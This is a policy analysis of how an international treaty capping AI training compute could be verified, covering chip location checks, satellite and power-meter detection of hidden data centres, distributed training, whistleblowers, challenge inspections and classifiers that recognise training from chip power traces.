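This accuracy may be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in Beijing. A treaty register needs greater accuracy, because a chip could be moved from a declared site to a warehouse across town. A landmark server inside the data centre would help, since a reply within a tenth of a millisecond shows that the chip is within 15 kilometres of it. But this method can't locate chips that are switched off or in transit, because they don't reply.

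Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across sites and could indicate which country the chips are in. But in March 2026 the American semiconductor trade association called compulsory tracking "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately assured him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The bill would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism, which could be a location check or on-site audits. A House committee passed it unanimously in March, and in November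 Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill.

The greater technical doubt is whether the chips are secure, because anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments with physical access to the chips will try this, and in 2024 they estimated that sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that timed replies backed by physical inspections are the most feasible option for export controls but have significant shortcomings.

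A treaty would also face a political problem. In July 2025 China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia over allegations that the company's H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Bruce Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). A government that considers these functions a threat is unlikely to accept a system run by Nvidia or Washington. CSET recommends that a certified third party operate the servers, but both sides of a treaty would have to trust it. Until they do, location checks can help inspectors decide where to look but can't replace a visit.

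### Missiles, tanks and chips

Arms inspectors have counted declared items before. START I limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The parties exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the treaty's first few years.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is in some ways a closer match, because it covered large numbers of movable items spread over many bases. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters in the treaty area. Each country declared what it held and where, and inspectors from other countries visited a share of the declared sites to check the lists. The first round of inspections lasted 120 days, the same period that MIRI allows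 for its first register. The system depended on continued consent, and Russia stopped sharing its data and accepting inspections in 2007.

That treaty's limits add up to about 158,000 items across both sides. The world has well over a hundred times as many AI chips, and the number is growing quickly, whereas the armies of the 1990s were shrinking. Chips are also far smaller. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors outside former missile factories could weigh any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, and could X-ray some. An AI chip fits in a backpack, and inspectors can tell little about what it can do by looking at it.

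Private companies own most AI chips, whereas governments owned the tanks and missiles limited by earlier treaties. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that many of the companies that train leading AI models don't own the chips they use. One data centre may therefore contain the work of many customers who never agreed to an inspection. If a small cluster had to move to a monitored building, MIRI's draft would let the company keep its chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues expect that the US Constitution would require the government to compensate owners if it had to seize their chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent than tank treaties for inspecting private businesses, because after the United States joined it, Congress passed a law in 1998 that made private companies comply.

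## Could a country hide enough chips to matter?

A country could probably hide a few thousand AI chips from satellites. If a government worked hard at secrecy, nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. How much such a site matters depends mostly on the treaty's cap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷.

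### Why hidden chips are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide enforcing a compute treaty into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find undeclared existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten ask which task fails first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

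Undeclared chips get harder to find each time the limit falls, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and inspectors have more ordinary buildings to rule out. Monitored chips remain manageable, since inspectors know where each one is and can cut the power to the building as a last resort. New chips are also manageable, because so few factories can make them that governments could halt production.

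This ranking is convincing, but the paper understates the difficulty of the first task. Cutting the power would stop a violation but would also cut off every hospital or weather service using the same data centre. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. More encouragingly, according to the paper, inspectors who controlled all new chips would need to find the hidden ones only once, when the treaty began, because nobody could add to the hidden stock afterwards.

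### What satellites and electricity records show

In 2025 Joshua Clymer released a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in its test sample that drew more than 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller sites (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are a very small sample, and the method's true limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a public program. Still, the result fits what engineers know about cooling, which is the main sign of a data centre visible from outside.

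Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s has to remove about 10 MW of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computing equipment fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to deserve a closer look.

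At 1,000 H100s the heat falls to about 1 MW, which air-cooled chillers can handle. These are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. At 100 H100s the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. Its packaged air conditioning is of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings, so a satellite has no outside feature to identify the site by.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some of which use up to 500 MW. At 1 MW, a data centre could be mistaken for a large hospital or cold store, and at 100 kW for any of millions of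 ordinary businesses. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation to get the records, whereas any country with a satellite can take pictures.

Satellites work best on sites far above the 10 MW line. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can make out their substations, rows of backup generators and the large round fans of cooling towers. A building of similar size with only trucks around its edges is probably a warehouse. In the report's two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, company announcements didn't always match what was on the ground. But satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building, or whether they are AI chips.

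Other sensors add less. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country.

### How many chips nobody has located

The public record of where chips are has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database grew from 13 of the largest American sites to 86 sites by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. A small team using permits and commercial satellite pictures has found perhaps half of the total without the right to enter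 any buildings.

Most of those sites are in the United States, where many documents are public and the owners aren't trying to hide. Even there, coverage is sparse for sites well above 10 MW. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that many sites under 100 MW could go unnoticed and together hold significant compute.

Ownership records cover more of the chip stock than maps do. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that researchers haven't traced to a named company, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Most of these other owners are probably not hiding anything. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists among them smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses with their own servers, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million H100-equivalents would remain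 unexplained after a thorough search, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest secret cluster.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction to the chip count for one company, Oracle, that lowered the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. A gap of that size in public estimates could therefore be either hidden chips or a counting error. A single site with a million H100s would need around 1,000 MW and be one of the largest data centres in the world, so a hidden stock of that size would have to be spread over many sites.

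Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape official control today. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export rules by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Customs records show traces of the trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch suggests how much went missing, but not where it went.

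Chips are harder to track under export controls than they would be under a treaty, because the receiving country has no duty to help. If China joined a treaty, its government would have to find and declare the smuggled chips. Other parties would then have to judge whether a declaration of, say, 500,000 chips was complete, when the true number could be three times that or little more than half of it.

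### Why a high cap is easier to verify

Suppose a government has hidden 10,000 H100s, about the largest site that satellites might miss without any special effort at secrecy. At 40% utilisation they perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

and they reach the proposed caps after very different times:

- 10²⁴ FLOP: 250,000 seconds, or about three days
- 10²⁵ FLOP: 29 days
- 10²⁶ FLOP: 290 days
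- 10²⁷ FLOP: about eight years

The same arithmetic can show how small a site inspectors need to be able to find. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Dividing the cap by that number gives the minimum number of H100s a hidden site would need to reach the cap within a year.

| Cap | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power | What a satellite picture might show |
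|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 80 | 0.08 MW | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 800 | 0.8 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 8,000 | 8 MW | Probably cooling towers, near the limit of detection |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 80,000 | 80 MW | A large cooling plant and a substation |

Inspectors could rely on satellites for much of their search under a treaty cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but under a cap of 10²⁴ they would need to find sites about a hundred times smaller than any that satellites detect reliably. A country that cheated using 8-bit arithmetic would need only half as many chips as each row of the table shows.

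A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be easier to verify than a lower one, but it would not have stopped any training run so far. Satellites are least useful for verifying the strictest limit, so drafters who want it have to depend on sales records, inspections and informants.

A determined state might be able to evade even the high cap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to manage. A site at the upper end could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a year.

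Better chips will also let more compute fit under the 10 MW line. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska that holds an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects it to hold 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 2,300 per megawatt. A 10 MW site with that average density would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in three and a half years. Control over new chips would slow this by making them harder for a government to obtain for a secret site.

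All these times are for training a new model. A hidden cluster could run an existing one from its first day.

### Training spread over many small sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place, but newer methods such as DiPaCo let them split the work among sites connected by slower links. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several data centres from training on machines contributed by volunteers. They warn that the trend towards these methods makes training harder to detect and shut down.

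The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already forbids distributed training above its limits. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable." Each site could stay below the 16-chip limit, and inspectors who found one could not easily tell that it was part of a larger operation.

The post therefore proposes a second limit, on memory. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, would also need monitoring. Chips have to hold a model, or their share of it, in memory while they train it, so memory restricts what a small site can contribute even when its arithmetic speed is within the rules. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites.

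The higher cost would probably not deter a government that had already decided to break a treaty. The number of sites matters more, because MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of them, and somebody has to equip and maintain each one. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so they could be wrong in either direction. They also describe a frontier-scale run, and a run just over MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need far fewer sites and people. MIRI's longer follow-up to the post, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), again recommends specific countermeasures rather than abandoning compute limits.

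The memory rule would also catch more innocent owners. A standard server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory but is only about as fast at arithmetic as 11 H100s. A university laboratory could own one unmonitored under the original draft, but not under the amended one.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Human sources can reveal a hidden site even if satellite pictures show no cooling towers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, treats human sources as a main way to detect hidden sites and satellite pictures as a supplement. It proposes whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, all of which already exist in other fields and need no new hardware.

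A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, so that they could spot false statements. Inspectors would regularly meet them in person, because a government might otherwise block the employees' reports. Anonymity and financial rewards would encourage them to come forward. Interviews could also expose people who never meant to reveal anything, since a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would ask only questions from a narrow list that both sides had accepted.

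These methods rely on AI projects being large. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and the lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the formula used for sampling chips gives a project of 287 people about a 94% chance of exposure and a project of 20 people an 18% chance.

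Inspectors' real odds are probably worse than this. A state would choose loyal people and watch them, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. In a country that punishes informants severely, each person's chance of reporting could be far below 1%. AI systems also do more and more of the engineering, which reduces the number of people who need to know. A project would still need technicians, suppliers and managers, and it would need more of them if it were divided among many sites. Human sources are therefore most useful for detecting distributed training, which is the hardest kind to detect by satellite.

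Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers without the suspected country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. The same would probably happen with chips, and it would leave smaller countries dependent on the United States or China for evidence. It would help that those two countries have a strong interest in catching each other, but a third country could hardly check an accusation based on secret sources.

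### Challenge inspections

A tip is useful only if inspectors can go and look. In a challenge inspection, one party to a treaty requests a visit to a site that another party never declared. MIRI's plan would allow the United States and China to demand such visits on suspicion and to choose some sites at random.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members the right to request challenge inspections since it took effect in 1997. No country has ever requested one, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention. In the treaty's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. A government that makes such a request may have to reveal how it knows about the site, risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and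 can expect a request in return.

Random visits would avoid part of this problem because they don't require an accusation. But they are a poor way to find a rare hidden site among millions of buildings, so a chip treaty would still depend on governments being willing to act on suspicion.

Syria's case shows that informants can reveal undeclared items, but that inspectors can lose the evidence if they are delayed. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme and still need assessment. Inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025, with the help of a new government. In August 2025, experts from the former regime told them about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo.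 Poor security delayed the visit until 27 January 2026, by which time the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them.

Servers are easier to move than chemical weapons, so a chip treaty would need to give inspectors faster access than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Much of the preparation is paperwork. As of May 2025, 20 of the convention's 193 members had given the OPCW, which carries out its inspections, no usable visa information for inspectors, 51 had not named an airport or other point of entry, and 107 had not supplied the radio frequencies that inspection teams need. A chip treaty could require this information before it took effect, while governments still had a reason to hurry.

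## Can inspectors tell what the chips are doing?

Inspectors can probably tell whether a single chip is training a model, running a finished one or doing something else. In two experiments in 2026, detectors identified the type of work correctly about 97 to 98% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that this method works across a full-size data centre, where even rare errors would add up to thousands of false alarms. Power readings give only a rough idea of how much computation took place.

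A treaty that only capped the number of chips a country could own wouldn't need checks on how those chips are used. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would just have to look for undeclared chips. MIRI's draft relies heavily on these checks, because it would let data centres run existing models while banning large training runs on the same chips.

Under the approach Baker and colleagues describe, operators would declare what each large cluster did, including the models, code and data. Inspectors would check that this work took place and obeyed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. Besides the human sources described in the previous section, their working paper sets out three technical ways to do this: security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, and external sensors combined with re-running samples of the declared work. They conclude that a determined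 state could probably get around all three until engineers make substantial progress.

### Security features on the chip

The most direct method is for each chip to record its own work. This relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a cryptographic certificate for every job, confirming, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. If the owner could not switch off secure boot, the software could also prevent anyone from deleting a certificate.

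A related feature, Confidential Computing, runs an agreed program on encrypted data from both sides and releases only the result, so an inspector could test a model without getting a copy. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing.

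As with location checks, the weakness is that the inspected state has physical access to the chips. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips the other might have designed or made. On-chip features therefore make more sense for a later stage of a treaty, after chip makers have had time to design chips for it.

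### Taps on the network

A network tap is a separate device that copies a random sample of the traffic between chips. Inspectors can compare this sample with the traffic the declared work should have produced. If a company declared only inference but its chips were exchanging training updates, inspectors could detect the mismatch.

Both sides can examine a tap before anyone installs it, so inspectors don't have to trust the AI chip. But the fastest links are often proprietary or sit in the same package as the chip, and manufacturers would have to redesign them before taps could capture all the traffic. Taps between servers or racks are easier to install but miss much of the traffic. Inspectors can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

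### Re-running declared work

Much of the later research builds on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that chips log their activity for later analysis, and that inspectors repeat parts of a model's training to see whether they get the declared result.

To let inspectors check how a model was trained, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose a random segment of the training, load the weights from its start and repeat the steps on a computer that both sides trust. They then compare the result with the weights that the developer saved at the end of the segment. If the developer had used different data or code, the two sets of weights would normally differ.

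A three-month run contains about 2,200 one-hour segments. Inspectors could re-run 22 of them with about 1% of the original computation. If a tenth of the segments were false, the inspectors would have a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of choosing at least one false segment, according to the sampling formula in the section on counting chips.

The comparison is hard because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 again gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order is fastest at the time, so an honest developer might not be able to reproduce its own result exactly.

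Baker and colleagues think this problem can be solved for inference. Operators would record the random numbers they used, repeat whole batches of requests rather than single ones, and do the arithmetic with whole numbers, because the order of addition doesn't affect their sum. The researchers estimate that storing the prompts and answers for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference, although keeping that data confidential is a separate problem. A state might also fabricate records of training it never did, and researchers are still developing tests to detect such fakes.

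### Compute accounting

Re-running samples of the declared work can show that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors would use compute accounting: adding up the declared work and comparing it with what the chips could have done in the same time. Undeclared work should make the declared jobs look unnecessarily slow, or make the chips use more power than those jobs need.

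The 1,000 H100s in the first section's example would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation. Suppose the operator declares only 8 × 10²³. The missing 2 × 10²³ could have gone to a secret training run twenty times the size at which MIRI's draft requires approval, or the chips could have run at 32% utilisation. To tell these explanations apart, inspectors would have to know how efficiently the declared work should run on that cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

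### How much computation a power trace can conceal

Power meters could help with the accounting because every operation uses energy. A meter on the supply cable also doesn't depend on the operator's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how closely such a meter could pin down the amount of computation. Their starting point is that

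total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

where the overhead includes cooling and the power an idle chip draws. The meter measures only the total. On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, the energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the precision of the numbers. The same total can therefore fit very different amounts of computation.

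The paper expresses hidden computation as a share of what the machine could do at full speed, in the declared number format, over the whole period. If inspectors have only the meter and can confirm the format of the declared work, the upper bound is 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work can use less precise numbers, which chips process faster. The bound may be too high, since it combines several worst cases that might never occur together. But the researchers concealed 0.41 in a direct test, so the true limit for that setup is between 0.41 and 1.16.

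Inspectors could re-run the declared work to measure how much energy it uses, which could lower the bound to 0.34. They would also need to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which nobody yet has a practical way to measure reliably from outside. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. Lowering it to 0.059 requires several further assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads whose energy use the researchers measured.

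These figures come from single chips, and the paper doesn't extend them to whole data centres. If the same shares did apply to a cluster of 1,000 H100s, hidden work could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, in:

- about 10 days at 1.16
- 28 days at 0.41
- 34 days at 0.34
- six and a half months at 0.059

A meter alone would therefore be a poor way to enforce MIRI's limit on a cluster of this size. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce, since hidden work would take about 27 years to reach it even at 1.16.

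### Recognising training from the chip's own readings

Inspectors can learn more from how the readings change over time than from their total. Training and inference use a chip differently, and a program can learn to tell them apart. This is called workload classification, and it doesn't require access to the model or its data.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a newer data-centre chip than the H100. The data cover 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work.

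The researchers' best detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It correctly judged whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time, compared with 62% for simply labelling every run as training. It mislabelled about 3% of other work as training. When the researchers taught the detector using one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy generally stayed above 90%, but it often dropped sharply when they switched between consumer and data-centre chips.

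The method needs no extra sensors and doesn't slow the chips down. But the readings come from the chip and reach inspectors through software the operator controls, so it needs the kind of on-chip security that Baker and colleagues consider unreliable today.

### Measuring current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The probe picks up the magnetic field of the current in the cable. They recorded 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including the idle chip. Ten recordings of each case gave 930 five-second traces.

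Their detector sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. The most distinctive sign of training was a drop in power while the chip adjusted the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference. The drop probably occurs because memory speed limits this step. The probe took about 10 million measurements a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one in 256, so a much slower sensor might be good enough.

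The experiment used one chip, and its inference runs covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers. The detector may also not transfer well to other recordings. When another researcher applied two versions of it to a different model on an H200, one mislabelled 2.4% of prompt reading as training and the other mislabelled all of it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) includes that test but mainly tries a different approach. Kimpson's detector learns from recordings of the current during the operator's declared work and raises an alarm when the current looks different. It doesn't need examples of training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters.

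On the test day, Kimpson inserted episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into declared inference. The detector caught all 188 complete episodes, usually within about three seconds, although an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work without any training.

In these studies, disguising the training made some detectors less accurate. Kimpson's method works only if the reference recording is genuine. Its alarm shows only that the chip was doing undeclared work, which could have been training a model or something harmless.

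### 11,000 false alarms an hour

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds good for a single chip. But if 100,000 chips had the same error rate and their errors were independent, the number of false alarms would be

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 per hour

If each took ten minutes to investigate, about 1,900 inspectors would need to be on duty at all times. The 3% error rate of Rahman and Tajdari's detector leads to a similar problem. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, none of them training, the detector would wrongly flag about 3,000 at any moment.

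The figure of 11,000 is very uncertain, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and did less than half an hour of inference. It raised no false alarms during inference, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of 6.3 an hour per chip. At that rate, 100,000 busy chips would raise 630,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could also be far below one in 8.8 hours.

A longer trial would settle this. Suppose inspectors could tolerate one false alarm a day across 100,000 chips, or one per 2.4 million chip-hours. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher, they would need about three times that, or 7.2 million chip-hours, without a false alarm. One H200 would take about 820 years to run for that long, but a data centre with 100,000 chips could do it in three days.

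### Combining signals from many chips

Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and respond only when several chips triggered alarms together. They would lose little by doing so, because a training run large enough to matter to a treaty uses many chips at once. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 80 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

At Kimpson's rate, the chance *p* that a given chip raises a false alarm in a given minute is about 0.0019. For a server with eight chips, the chance that *k* of them do so in the same minute is approximately

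(number of ways to choose *k* chips out of eight) × *p*ᵏ

There are 28 ways to choose two chips out of eight, which gives about 0.0001. With 12,500 servers and 60 minutes in an hour, that makes about 75 false alarms an hour instead of 11,000. Stricter rules reduce the number much further:

| When inspectors respond | False alarms from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Any one chip raises an alarm | 11,000 an hour |
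| Two of a server's eight chips do so in the same minute | 75 an hour |
| Three of eight | 7 a day |
| Four of eight | One every two months |

If all eight chips were training, most should raise an alarm within seconds, so waiting for four would cost little time.

The table assumes that the errors are independent, which is probably not quite true. A software update or a hot afternoon could change the current in thousands of chips at once. Kimpson found that a reference recorded over about four minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. If all the chips in a server drifted like that, requiring four alarms would do little to prevent false alarms. Recording the reference over several days would help, but nobody has tested the method on more than one chip at a time.

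### One meter for a whole data centre

Putting a sensor on every chip would also mean making and installing millions of devices. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead proposes a single meter on the whole site's power supply.

The method works because chips that train a model together work in step. They all calculate, then exchange results, and their power use falls by about 30% during the exchange. The cycle repeats roughly once a second. When the power use of 100,000 chips rises and falls together, the swing is 100,000 times as large as for one chip. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out, so they grow only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 316 times those of one chip. Training should therefore stand out more at a large site than at a small one.

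The researchers' program uses a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves to look for a regular cycle whose speed drifts slowly. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second.

A test run every five minutes with a 1% false alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at each site. The researchers reduced this number by combining evidence from many five-minute periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised only three false alarms, few enough for inspectors to investigate properly.

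All of this evidence comes from simulated data centres. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real power traces. The meter also can't measure the size of a training run. If a treaty allowed small runs, as MIRI's does, a permitted run could set off the alarm, and inspectors would have to go back to compute accounting to check whether it was within the limit.

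### Scientific codes and other non-AI work

A treaty that restricts AI training needs a reliable way to recognise work that isn't AI, or it will disrupt scientists who use the same chips. The experiments have tested this only lightly. Of Rahman and Tajdari's 185 non-AI runs, 65 were scientific computing. These included Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, and n-body simulations, which calculate the motion of many objects under forces such as gravity. The rest were cryptocurrency mining (36), graphics and video (36), idle chips (34) and miscellaneous work (14).

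Apart from the idle chip, Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI workloads were short routines that the chip repeated throughout the recording, such as sorting numbers or copying memory. They included some building blocks of scientific programs, namely two kinds of Fourier transform and a sparse matrix-vector product, which multiplies a table of mostly zeros by a list of numbers. But the researchers didn't test a complete scientific application, such as a climate model. Kimpson's non-AI workloads were also synthetic and included no scientific programs.

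Real simulations could be harder to recognise. Many of them divide a problem among chips that calculate for a while and then exchange results, much as chips do in training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five non-training loads with a similar cycle, including one non-AI calculation, and their detectors labelled at least 97% of the traces as training. A large climate model might therefore trigger the site meter, although nobody has tested this.

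Kimpson's approach would create a different difficulty for research centres. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, as intended, but it also flagged all of a declared workload when Kimpson left that workload out of the reference. A company that runs a few models could record each of them in advance, but a university centre whose users bring new programs every week would have to keep making new recordings or accept frequent alarms.

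Baker and colleagues say operators should declare non-AI work like any other use. Inspectors could then judge whether the declaration was plausible. If a major AI company said it had used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, for example, inspectors would have good reason to look more closely. They can verify the output of some work, such as cryptocurrency mining, quickly and without repeating the calculation. Most simulations can't be checked this way, so inspectors would probably have to re-run samples.

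### Kind is not purpose

Even a perfect detector of this type would only sort work into training, inference and everything else. Baker and colleagues consider these categories too coarse to complete any of the main verification tasks, because a rule may forbid one sort of training and allow another. The categories also don't show what the work is for. Using a model to search drone footage for targets and running a customer-service chatbot would both count as inference.

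Re-running declared work can reveal more, because it gives the trusted computer access to the code and data. A test there might show that a model had learned to recognise tanks, but not whether an army would use it to choose targets or a peacekeeping mission would use it to monitor a ceasefire. Military and civilian weather forecasting may not differ at all, since an air force and a farming ministry can use the results of the same run.

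## Would a limit on chips limit military power?

A limit on chips would restrain some kinds of military power but barely affect others. Armed forces benefit from AI chips and large computers in at least four ways: training frontier models, running finished models in data centres, putting small models on drones and missiles, and simulating weapons. A training cap would deny them more capable models but let them keep the ones they have. None of the proposed limits would do much about drones, and a country can simulate weapons without AI chips.

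The table compares these uses with a training cap such as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP, a site limit such as the 10,000 H100-equivalents in *A Narrow Path*, and a national chip ceiling, which no current proposal includes.

| Military use | Training cap | Site limit | National chip ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Stops new models above the cap | Slows training | Leaves room for fewer runs |
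| Running models in data centres | Leaves existing models in use | Little effect, since copies can run at many sites | Limits the number of copies |
| Small models on drones and missiles | Almost none, because the training runs are tiny | None | None, unless drone processors count as AI chips |
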